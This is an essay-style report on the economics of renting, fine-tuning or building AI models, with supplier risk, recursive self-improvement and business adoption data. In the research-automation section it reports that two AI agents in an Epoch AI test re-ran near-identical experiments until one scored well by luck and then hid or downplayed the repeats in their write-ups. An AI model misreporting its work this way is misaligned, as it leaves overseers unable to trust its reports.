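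Safeguards on rented models may hinder security teams more than attackers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that OpenAI paired its November price cut for Astra with stricter safeguards, which it said might interfere with some vulnerability research and security testing. Attackers can use open-weight models and remove any safeguards. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A defender who cannot get access to the strongest models may have to work with the same tools as the attacker. Laboratories can partly address this by approving known security teams for fuller access, but a small company may wait longer for approval than a large bank.

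### When a supplier changes the price, the terms or the access

Customers have lost access to good models, usually for reasons other than poor performance. On 16 June 2026, a week after Claude Fable 5's release, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed it as the highest-scoring model but "currently unavailable". In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a coding software company, with about five days' notice, after reports that OpenAI was going to buy Windsurf. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over the company's limits on their military use. Anthropic went to court, but agencies that had built services on Claude still had to plan for losing access.

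Smaller changes are more common. In September OpenAI withdrew GPT-6 Sol in favour of a new version within a week of its release, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The replacement was better and slightly cheaper, but a hospital or an insurer that must show a regulator how its system behaves would still have to test it before using it.

The usual answer is to have several suppliers. This worked reasonably well for anyone who had been using Fable 5 in June, because Claude Opus 4.8 was only four points behind it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only five. Windsurf had a harder time because many of its users wanted Claude in particular. It bought some capacity from other companies that hosted Claude and steered users towards Google's Gemini at a discount.

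Buying one model through several cloud companies gives a firm less protection than using models from different developers. *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on a price-comparison site, lists eight ways to buy that model, and OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft all charge the same basic price. If Amazon's service fails, the firm can send its work to Microsoft's. If OpenAI retires the model or raises its price, the change is likely to affect all eight options. To protect itself against that, the firm needs a model from a second developer that it has already tested on its own work.

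An open-weight model is a better defence against losing access altogether. Once a firm has a copy, the developer cannot withdraw it, and the firm can run it on its own machines or pay any of several hosting companies. Such a model may also be cheap to run. The programmer Simon Willison pointed to results in which DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about 3 cents a task, a tenth of the cost of models with similar or lower scores.

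The firm gives up some quality in exchange, and how much depends on the work. It also relies on developers continuing to publish new weights, which they may not do. The Chinese company Alibaba had published the weights of many earlier Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, as available only through a paid service. The firm can keep using an old copy, but that copy falls further behind newer models each month.

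Open-weight models also limit what suppliers can charge, even to customers who never use them. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that these models threaten the leading laboratories less than people think, because the laboratories are making their own models cheaper so fast. This is mostly good for buyers, since a supplier has real power over prices only for the newest capabilities, and a firm that can use slightly older ones has plenty of alternatives.

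Contracts can cover some of the remaining risks. A buyer can ask for a fixed version of the model, a price ceiling, and several months' notice before the supplier retires it. Large customers are more likely to get these terms than small ones. But no contract overrides a government order, and software suppliers commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. If the insurer's fees have fallen to $770,000 a year, it could recover at most about that much, however much business it lost.

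### Suppliers that learn from their customers and compete with them

The insurer gives a rented model its claims, its internal rules and the corrections its staff make. The main laboratories promise business customers that they will not train on this material by default, and they would lose a great deal of trust if they broke that promise. A laboratory can still learn a lot while keeping it. Anthropic, for example, publishes an Economic Index of the tasks people and businesses use Claude for, based on usage records with identities removed. A laboratory can use such records to find the kinds of work its model is used for most, and so where it might sell a product of its own.

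Some companies that rent a model already compete with its supplier. Anthropic released a set of tools for legal work at the end of January 2026. A few days later, shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research and had built some of its products on Claude, fell by more than a tenth in a day. Anthropic's Claude Code also competes with coding assistants from companies that rent Claude to power them.

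The risk that a model supplier will compete with its customers is greatest for firms whose product is mostly software or information, since a better model can replace much of it. An insurer, by contrast, also needs capital, a licence and years of data on what claims cost. Anthropic would need all of these to compete, and would probably earn more by selling models to insurers than by competing with them.

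The laboratories have also started installing AI for customers. OpenAI has set up a deployment company, and Anthropic has formed a venture with the investment firm Blackstone and others. Both offer engineers who work inside a customer's business and rebuild its processes around the laboratory's models. This helps firms that cannot hire such engineers themselves. Blackstone owns stakes in hundreds of companies, which are natural first customers for the venture, so these companies may get help before their competitors do.

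These services bear on the fourth premise, that adoption teaches an organisation something lasting. If the laboratory's engineers do the redesign, they learn which steps in claims handling cause trouble and how to fix them, and they can use that knowledge at the next insurer. Firms have long hired consultancies that also work for their competitors. Consultancies manage the conflict with confidentiality clauses and separate teams, which protect documents well but can't stop engineers from remembering good ideas.

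A laboratory's engineers have another conflict of interest that independent consultants may not share, because their employer earns more if the finished system works only with its own models. The insurer can guard against this by keeping ownership of the test cases, the instructions to the model and the records of its runs, and by withholding the final payment until the system passes the same tests on another developer's model. If the insurer's own staff also work alongside the engineers, the company keeps some of what was learned after the engineers leave.

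### Being behind and being cut off

Suppose an unreleased model would raise the insurer's saving from 5% to 6% of its office costs, and it reaches the market in six months. The extra percentage point is worth $10 million a year, so the delay costs the insurer $5 million. If no other insurer has the model either, no competitor can use it to take the insurer's business during those six months.

Now suppose that a fifth of the insurer's office work, worth $200 million a year, goes through a single rented model, and the supplier cuts it off. About $3.8 million of work goes undone each week. By the second week, the loss is larger than the cost of waiting six months for the better model, and it keeps growing as unpaid customers complain and the backlog grows. The insurer could ask its employees to do the work by hand, but if it made its 5% saving by cutting staff, some of the people who knew how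 to do that work will have left.

If the insurer has a tested fallback that saves 4% instead of 5%, losing its main supplier costs only about $190,000 a week, plus the work of switching. Even if preparing and testing the fallback cost $2 million, it would pay for itself in the first week of a cut-off. A second supplier is therefore a much better use of the insurer's money than trying to build a model that matches the frontier. Deep adoption makes the second supplier more urgent, because employees can carry on for a while without a separate AI tool but not without a model their process is built around.

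## When training a model of one's own pays

An organisation that cannot justify building a frontier model can still own part of its AI. It can fine-tune an existing model, train a small one from scratch, or rent a model and own the software, tests and data used with it.

In PYMNTS's *Companies Want to Own Their AI, Not Rent It* (2026), Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building models, says a general-purpose model can cost five to ten times as much to run as a specialised one. Companies that sell such tools have a commercial reason to favour owning a model, and even if Oumi is right, the saving may not last.

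### Fine-tuning an existing model

Suppose the insurer wants a model that reads a claim and decides whether to pay it, refuse it or pass it to a specialist. The team first sets aside a thousand past claims as a test and measures how well the best rented model handles them. If the rented model is good enough and cheap enough, the project can stop. Otherwise, the team collects several thousand more claims, and experienced staff correct any decision that was wrong at the time. The team trains an open-weight model on these examples, tests it on the claims it set aside, and runs it alongside human staff for a while before relying on it. When the policy wording changes, the team has to update the examples and retrain the model.

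Most teams leave the model's original parameters alone and train a small correction to them, a method known as low-rank adaptation. A model stores its parameters in large tables, or matrices. If W is one of these, with d rows and d columns, the tuned model uses

W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. With d at 4,096 and r at 16, the team trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. It can also keep several corrections, one for each task, on top of a single copy of the model.

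The computing is cheap. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (the word fragments that language models process). If the insurer trains a model of 8 billion parameters on 20,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times, it needs about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. That takes four hours on one H100 chip and costs about $8 at the $2 an hour used earlier. People cost far more, as these invented but plausible figures show.

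| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the examples | 20,000 claims, 10 minutes each, $50 an hour | $167,000 |
| Training | 100 attempts at $8 | $800 |
| Engineers | Two, at $200,000 each | $400,000 |

The fixed cost is about $570,000 a year. Suppose the insurer would otherwise pay $10 million a year in rent for this work, and its own model costs a fifth as much to run, the lower end of Oumi's claim. The model then saves 80% of the rent, so it pays as long as the rent is above about $710,000 a year. If rental prices fall 13-fold a year, the insurer still comes out about $2.3 million ahead in the first year, but after 12 months the same work rents for $770,000 a year and the advantage is almost gone. If prices fall only fivefold a year, the advantage lasts about 20 months. Both results assume that the insurer's running costs fall as fast as rents. If they stayed at $2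 million a year while rents fell 13-fold, the advantage would end after about six months.

Cost alone is therefore a weak reason to fine-tune unless the volume is very large. The case is stronger when the work depends on knowledge that general models lack. Morgan Stanley had a lot of old software in languages such as Cobol, some of it in versions that few other companies use. In January 2025 it launched DevGen.AI, a tool that turns this code into plain-English descriptions that programmers can use to write a modern replacement. The bank built the tool on OpenAI's GPT models and tuned it on its own code. PYMNTS reports the bank's estimate that the tool reviewed more than 9 million lines and saved about 15,000 developers a total of 280,000 hours. That averages just under two minutes per line, which is plausible for old, unfamiliar code, and less than 19 hours per developer. The bank has not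 said how a general model would have done on the same code.

In its own case study, Oumi describes a similar project at a large American bank that it does not name, where a general-purpose system had failed roughly half of its code-translation tests. In both projects, programmers can run the new code and check whether it does what the old code did, which favours a specialised model. Where nobody can say what a correct answer looks like, a team can neither build good training examples nor tell whether the tuning helped.

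A general model can also overtake a tuned one, as happened at Harvey, which sells AI to law firms. Harvey worked with OpenAI to train a custom model on American case law, using the equivalent of 10 billion tokens. Lawyers preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. In *The Case for Specialized AI*, Chen and Burch (2026), who work at the investment firm Contrary, cite this result as evidence for specialisation. They omit Harvey's announcement in May 2025 that seven general models, three of them from developers other than OpenAI, were beating the Harvey system first tested on the company's own legal benchmark less than a year earlier. Harvey began offering its customers models from Anthropic and Google as well.

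Chen and Burch also cite Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model, which in May 2023 scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. By November, Microsoft researchers had reached 90.2% with GPT-4, using better prompts and no medical training.

### Training a small model from scratch

Training from scratch means collecting all the data, choosing a design, testing it in small runs, paying for one long run and then teaching the model to do particular tasks. The best-known attempt by a company outside the AI industry is BloombergGPT, a language model for finance that the data company Bloomberg described in March 2023. Bloomberg trained the 50-billion-parameter model on general text and its own archive of financial documents, which held 363 billion tokens. The work took about 1.3 million chip-hours, which would cost about $2.6 million at $2 an hour, excluding salaries.

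BloombergGPT did better on financial tasks than open models of similar size. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before Bloomberg published these results, and later that year researchers at Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan compared the two models on existing financial tests. GPT-4 got about 76% right on questions about company reports that needed several steps of arithmetic, while BloombergGPT got 43%, but BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people and organisations in documents. Bloomberg never sold the model separately, and ASKB, the assistant it later built for its terminals, uses a mix of language models.

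Bloomberg's archive was an advantage, but general models had also been trained on plenty of financial text, and the harder questions depended more on reasoning than on knowing finance. Training a model from scratch is more likely to succeed when the data looks nothing like the public internet. In May 2025 the payments company Stripe said it had trained a model on tens of billions of card transactions. It reported that the share of card-testing attacks it detected on its large customers rose from 59% to 97%. In these attacks, criminals make many small purchases to see which stolen card numbers work. A general model is unlikely to overtake Stripe's soon, because Stripe has an enormous number of records that no AI laboratory has, and it eventually learns which payments were fraudulent.

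Sansan, a Japanese company, makes software that reads business cards, invoices and contracts. Its managing director, Kazunori Fukuda, writes in TechNode Global that the general models it tried could not read small, dense print because their developers had trained them on low-resolution images. Sansan's first model of its own was unstable and needed too much memory, so its engineers moved to a simpler design. The new model was as accurate as the company's existing text-recognition system but cost significantly more to run. Business units showed little interest until the engineers ran each unit's own documents through the model and shared the results.

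Fukuda's account gives less support than he suggests for his conclusion that the future of enterprise AI belongs to builders. The company took a large technical risk and at first got equal accuracy at a higher price, and he gives no figures for what it gained later. General models have also become much better at reading documents since the generation he describes, so a firm with the same problem today should test them again before it builds anything.

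### Owning the layer around a rented model

A firm can follow Nadella's advice to own the tests and records around a model without training one itself. It can rent a model, connect it to the firm's records, decide what the model may see and do, and send every request through the firm's own software. When a laboratory releases a new model, the firm runs its tests and switches if the results are better. A firm that has fine-tuned a model must train and test again to get the same improvement.

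This surrounding software can handle much of the task. Chen and Burch report that Harvey's system makes between 30 and 1,500 model calls for each legal question because it splits the question into smaller jobs, such as finding cases and checking citations. They also describe constrained decoding, in which software blocks any output that does not fit a set format. The insurer could use it to ensure that every claim gets one of its 40 approved decision codes. The code might still be wrong, so the insurer would still need the tests.

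The main expenses are engineers' time and the test cases. The $167,000 the insurer spent checking old claims is worthwhile here too, because correct answers to real claims are useful for judging any model, including future ones.

In *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, the entrepreneur Stephen Messer (2026) warns that a firm can lose control of this layer without noticing. He recalls that companies wrote their business rules in PL/SQL, a language that only Oracle's databases could run, so leaving Oracle years later meant rewriting decades of code. He expects the AI laboratories to try something similar with their tools for building agents. Messer promotes his own AI companies in the article, but the Oracle comparison is good, and a buyer can act on it cheaply by keeping its instructions and records in ordinary formats.

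An organisation that must keep its data private does not necessarily need to train its own model. If a hospital is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company, it can run an unmodified open-weight model on its own machines. Whether it should also fine-tune that model depends on how well the model does in the hospital's tests.

### If AI speeds up AI research

Renting a model is attractive partly because the laboratories stay close to one another in capability. That could change if AI speeds up AI research. A laboratory uses its best model to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas, so the next model arrives sooner. That model is better at the same work, so the one after it arrives sooner too. AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement. A laboratory three months ahead would have the better model for research, and its lead could grow instead of fading.

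The loop only works this way under certain conditions. AI has to speed up research as a whole, and slow steps can prevent that. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 90% of the work goes ten times as fast, research as a whole goes 5.3 times as fast. Even if that 90% took no time, the speed-up could not exceed ten. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, which should make the slow steps easier to see. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese article, describes some slow steps that software cannot shorten much, such as training runs that last months and building data centres, which takes years.

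Better models must also raise the pace of progress faster than the remaining problems get harder, and they must raise the leader's pace more than its rivals'. Suppose a leader is four months ahead and each laboratory normally makes one month of progress a month. If AI raises only the leader's pace to 1.7 months of progress a month, the lead grows to more than 12 months within a year. If AI raises both laboratories' pace to 1.7, the follower has the same amount of progress to make up but does so in 2.4 months, so a speed-up that all laboratories share shortens the lead in time.

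OpenAI has published the most detail about its own research. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that when researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, since the mix of tasks changed.

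The averages cover very different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. Those interviewed credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The sample is small, but ideas are the most important thing AI could contribute to the loop.

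Google DeepMind's evidence is mixed. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Huxiu, AI made 91.3% of the laboratory's code changes by September, but people still had to steer or contribute to 88.1% of the changes it merged into its software. But on 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

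The two statements may be compatible. The October data ended before Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu was also using the term loosely, for AI that helps people design, train and debug new models, and, as Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, he did not claim that the loop runs by itself. Four releases in five weeks show that Google can finish products quickly, but they don't show that capability is growing faster. The October report deserves more weight because it was based on numbers and because a company has little to gain from announcing that its AI has not sped it up.

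Independent tests suggest that agents are still poor at research when they work alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 chip-hours each to invent a training method. Epoch compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for its slower training, and it seems to have copied older techniques. Fable's brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, then hid or played down the repeats in their write-ups. A laboratory that used such agents would have to check everything they reported.

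*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a test with a similar outcome. Agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They managed all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. These are very few cases, and newer models have come out since. The agents also worked without human help, whereas a laboratory can speed up its work a lot by combining agents with good researchers.

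The best evidence for a real speed-up concerns Anthropic. The research organisation METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI probably explained most of the increase. METR had no controlled comparison, and The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

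The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its mind because of that estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. In the formula Tadepalli uses, progress depends on research labour to the power 0.55, so a laboratory with fixed computing power would need about 2.6 times as many researchers to progress 1.7 times as fast. All the forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown.

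Their forecast could be right, but it relies heavily on one estimate for one company. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had hardly changed, and even their most aggressive model gave a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had instead overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

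AI is probably speeding up research at some laboratories already. There is much less evidence that one of them is gaining more than the others, and the top rankings still change within weeks. The gap between these laboratories and everyone else is more likely to widen than the gaps among them. OpenAI valued the typical researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI pays only the computing costs, while a newcomer would pay a competitor roughly the list price.

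Recursive self-improvement would not make a frontier model worth building for the insurer. Even if it produced a model that could do all the insurer's office work and that no laboratory would rent out, such a model could save the insurer at most $1 billion a year, and keeping up with the frontier would still cost $5 billion or more. The insurer would also start further behind than it would today.

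A growing lead would undermine the assumption that new capabilities soon go on sale at falling prices. A laboratory well ahead of its rivals could charge far more, choose which customers to serve, or sell the finished service itself. Rapid progress could also make some early adoption work obsolete, for instance if next year's agents could redesign a claims process in a week. Both possibilities are reasons to prefer short contracts and to avoid spending heavily on software that only makes up for the weaknesses of today's models.

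The possibility that leads will start to grow matters more to companies that could plausibly reach the frontier. It gives Meta, for example, a further reason to keep trying, because stopping and resuming later could cost far more. A large government might pay to train its own model for similar reasons, especially if it feared losing access to foreign models, even though it would never earn the money back.

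## How deeply firms use AI and whether the deepest users do better

Most organisations will keep renting their models, so what they gain depends largely on how they use them. The third premise is that they do little with them. Published adoption rates for 2025 and 2026 range from about a tenth to nine-tenths of companies, mostly because researchers counted different things as use and asked different people.

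### What counts as using AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large rotating sample of businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about use "in producing goods or services". It then widened the question to "any of its business functions", which includes work such as marketing and bookkeeping. Willison (2026) warns in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that answers from before and after the change are not comparable. Under the narrow wording, the rate rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The first survey with the broad wording gave 17.3%. Combining the two series would therefore show a surge in adoption that mostly reflects the new question.

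The Bureau reported a rate of 19.8% in late April 2026. The newest figure is 25.0%, for the two weeks to 1 November. It comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page where an AI consultant republishes the Census data. By then the Bureau had changed the question's wording again, because an executive order had renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The new question explains the term, and the rate barely moved, from 24.6% to 24.2% in the next survey.

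Most American firms are very small, which pulls down the average rate of AI use. Willison's chart shows that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, averaged over six surveys to early October, compared with 23.3% of firms with one to four. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but these firms employed 32% of workers.

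Other estimates of AI use cover different groups of firms. Ramp, which provides company payment cards, counts a customer as an adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives what appears to be Ramp's figure as a share of "all businesses", although Ramp has data only on its own customers. In *AI adoption in 2026*, the investor Nathan Benaich (2026) cites Ramp's rate alongside one from the consultancy McKinsey, which surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries. He points out that more than a third of them worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

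| Firms covered | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US employers, October 2026 | Any business function, last two weeks | 25% |
| US employers with 250 or more staff, to early October 2026 | The same | 41% |
| Ramp's customers, September 2026 | A payment for an AI product that month | 56% |
| Firms in Yotzov and colleagues' survey | Executive says the firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| Organisations in McKinsey's survey, May to June 2026 | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
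| S&P 500 companies, 2025 | AI deeply integrated, according to the annual report | 11% |

A company that uses a few paid chatbot licences could count as an adopter in every row except the last. Only the last row is about deep adoption, and it relies on an unusual measure.

### Scoring annual reports with a language model

Yang Yu and four colleagues, in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, collected the companies' annual reports for 2016 to 2025. These filings are long and mention AI only here and there, so the researchers first pulled out every paragraph containing a term from a list of AI keywords. They then gave the paragraphs to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and told it to answer with a single score:

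1. The company reports no AI use of its own.
2. It is exploring AI or preparing for it.
3. AI is in particular products or processes, but the company does not stress any financial effect.
4. AI is in production, and the company expects savings or revenue from it.
5. AI is central to strategy and results, and runs through the whole business.

For 2024 Meta got a 5, FedEx a 4 and the payments company Fiserv a 3.

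To check the scores, the researchers averaged them by industry. These averages had a correlation of 0.76 with the Census survey and 0.87 with Ramp's payments, where 1 would be a perfect match. The method therefore ranks industries sensibly, but these correlations are weak evidence that it scores individual companies correctly. Apple scores 1 every year, although it has long sold phones with AI features. Best Buy falls from 3 in 2022 to 1 in 2024 and returns to 3 in 2025, which looks more like a change in how the company writes its report than a change in its shops.

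A firm can also score highly by selling to the AI industry. Amphenol, which makes connectors and cables, many of them for data centres, rose from 1 in 2023 to 5 in 2025. Cases like this could distort the results, because technology companies make up about two-thirds of the firms that score 5.

Deep adoption is rare outside technology. No bank or insurer in the index scored 5 in 2025. About 9% of the insurers scored 4 and 61% scored 3, the level Yu and colleagues call the pilot phase. If the filings are a fair guide, an insurer that now made AI a working part of its claims process would be ahead of most large American insurers.

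### What employees do with ChatGPT

Annual reports show little of what employees do from day to day. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies this using OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version sold to organisations. Three of the five authors list OpenAI as their only affiliation, and the other two, from Columbia and Wharton, worked on the study as paid contractors. OpenAI benefits from reports of fast growth, but no one could have studied these records without its permission.

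The records cover organisations that signed up between January 2024 and March 2026. The system produced seven times as much text for them in March 2026 as in June 2025. For organisations that had already joined by June 2025, it produced about four times as much, so they accounted for about half of the total growth.

The amount of text can rise without more work being done, because some models write longer answers. To see who was using the product, the researchers examined 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations six months after each signed up. At the average organisation, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of active users, and executives, founders and partners about 9%. Early-career staff sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in the same firm.

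For a smaller group of 973 organisations, software sorted 8.7 million messages into 60 kinds of task. In a given week, more than half of active users asked for help with documentation or technical writing, and nearly half asked for help with technical digital work.

Most of this growth looks like regular use. The study would miss much of the deep adoption that exists, because it leaves out models that companies connect directly to their own software. The growth still weakens a simple version of the third premise, because organisations that pay for AI are using much more of it than they did, even if few have rebuilt a process around it.

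### Unused capability or unreliable models

The AI laboratories attribute the small number of firms using AI deeply to a capability overhang, which assumes that the models could already do the work. The rival explanation is that the models are not yet reliable enough, in which case a firm that holds back is being sensible. Yu and colleagues think both causes matter, and add that gradual adoption can be wise when a new technology may cause unforeseen damage.

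AI agents have become much more reliable in a year. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

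Whether a given success rate is useful depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a person needs h hours to do a project and v hours to check an AI's attempt, and does the project from scratch if the attempt fails. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected time is

v + (1 − p)h

This is less than h only if p is greater than v/h. For a ten-hour project that takes two hours to check, the AI has to succeed more than 20% of the time.

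| Success rate | Expected hours, with 2 hours of checking | Expected hours, with 5 hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 10 |
| 2.5% | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| 21% | 9.9 | 12.9 |
| 41.3% | 7.9 | 10.9 |

By this reckoning, a firm that kept agents away from such projects in October 2025 was right, and there was no overhang to speak of. With Fable 5.2 the same firm could save about a fifth of its time, as long as checking is quick. If checking takes five hours, it should still do the work by hand. (The model's own cost is left out, but it is usually small next to ten hours of a professional's pay.)

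The index is only a rough guide to office work. Its projects come with a brief and the necessary files, whereas a claims handler may have to find the facts in several systems. But the projects also include animation and architectural design, which are harder than writing most letters to policyholders. A firm can test whether a current model is good enough for its work by running it on past cases. If the model handles them well and staff still do the work by hand, the obstacle is inside the firm, but better training or management will not help if the model fails too often.

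The timing of adoption gives some clues about the economy as a whole. Chatterji and colleagues found that use accelerated in early 2026 among all groups of customers at once, whether they had joined recently or two years before. If firms were mainly learning how to use AI, each group should have sped up at a similar point after signing up. They conclude that something affected customers in general. Better models are an obvious candidate, which would favour the reliability explanation, but pressure from managers or publicity about AI could have had the same effect.

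The share of firms using AI at all fits the internal explanation better. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, reported by TechInformed, compared firms' plans with what they did. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% were. Models improved a lot in those months, yet adoption grew almost exactly as firms had planned. Perhaps firms start using AI according to their own plans, and how much they then use it depends on the quality of the models.

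In some cases, the firm also clearly supplied what was missing. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) describes how the accounting firm KPMG added its own records of past software migrations to an assistant it bought from the software company SAP. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving around 90 minutes a day. KPMG's competitors can buy the same assistant, but they don't have these records. Castellacci found this single case in an inventory of successes, so it shows that an overhang can exist but not how common it is.

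The best evidence would come from an experiment that gave similar firms the same model, helped half of them reorganise their work, and later gave all of them a better model. If the help raised use more than the new model did, the overhang explanation would be stronger. Until someone does this on a large scale, the low rate of deep adoption only partly supports the third premise. Firms use little of the AI they can buy, but some of what they leave unused would not have been profitable.

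### What firms report about results

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not changed productivity or employment at their own firm over the past three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Similarly, in the Census Bureau's survey of November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of respondents reported no change in employment because of AI. Tabarrok notes that the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

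Small gains are easy to miss in a whole firm's results, so some executives who reported no effect may have overlooked one. The executives also answered before the models of the second half of 2026 came out. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%.

The invented insurer's 5% saving is more ambitious than that, but not by much, because it applies only to office work. If office work made up 28% of a typical firm's costs, a 5% saving there would cut total costs by 1.4%.

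Yu and colleagues used company accounts to compare each firm's net profit margin (profit as a share of revenue) with its own margin in other years and with other firms' margins in the same year. Outside technology, margins followed the J-curve's pattern of an early dip and a later gain. They were 2.7 percentage points lower when firms were piloting AI than when they reported no AI use, and 12.6 points higher when firms had adopted it deeply.

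The estimates at both ends of that curve are uncertain. When the researchers also allowed for trends within each sector, the dip shrank to 1.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. The gain at the top grew to 15 points, but it is based on only 19 cases of deep adoption outside the technology sector. The average margin in the whole sample was 12%, so a rise of 12.6 points would roughly double a typical company's profit, which AI is unlikely to have done alone. Among technology companies, the gain was about 5 points, or 2.6 after allowing for sector trends.

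The profit gain did not come with higher productivity. Compared with firms that reported no AI use, revenue per employee was about 4% lower in firms that were exploring or piloting AI and about the same in deep adopters. Profit can still rise if, for example, a firm spends less on outside suppliers. Revenue per employee is also a crude measure, since it falls when a company passes its savings on to customers through lower prices. But if deep adoption had let the same staff do much more work, revenue per employee should have been at least somewhat higher. Yu and colleagues say that their results are correlations and do not show that AI caused anything.

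Reviewing the wider research on firms, Castellacci describes the productivity effects as positive on average but still limited.

### The dip in American factories

The most detailed evidence for the dip comes from manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to ask factories about AI in 2021, before ChatGPT. About 23% of plants used at least some AI, such as machine vision for quality control or software that predicts when equipment will fail. The researchers combined the answers into an index of how much AI each plant used, and measured changes in it in standard deviations, a common unit for how widely plants differ.

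Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on the index were 1.33% less productive, after controlling for size, equipment, management practices and other technology. But plants choose whether to use AI, so this figure combines the effect of AI with the effects of whatever led them to use it.

To separate the two, the researchers used an instrumental variable. This is something that makes some plants use more AI but has no other effect on their productivity. They chose the plant manager's answer to a question about obstacles. About 12% of managers said that a lack of AI expertise held them back, and plants whose managers did not say this used about 8% more AI. If the answer is linked to productivity only through AI use, then

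effect of AI = difference in productivity ÷ difference in AI use

By this method, one standard deviation more AI made a plant 44% less productive. The estimate is this large largely because of the division. If the 8% means 0.08 of a standard deviation, the plants without the obstacle were about 5% less productive than the others, and dividing by 0.08 multiplied that gap by more than twelve. The division also magnifies errors, so if something unrelated to AI made those plants 1% less productive, it would account for about a fifth of the estimated effect.

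The researchers tested their assumption in workshops that make small custom orders and in single-plant firms, where the manager's answer did not predict AI use. It did not predict productivity there either, as one would expect if the answer affects productivity only through AI use. They also stress that the 44% loss applies not to a typical plant but to plants that would use AI only if expertise was no obstacle. These made up about 3% of the sample and were much less digitised than average. When the researchers instead followed firms from 2012 to 2017, more AI use went with a productivity loss of about 2%. A small early loss is therefore well supported, but a loss of nearly half is not a sensible forecast for most firms.

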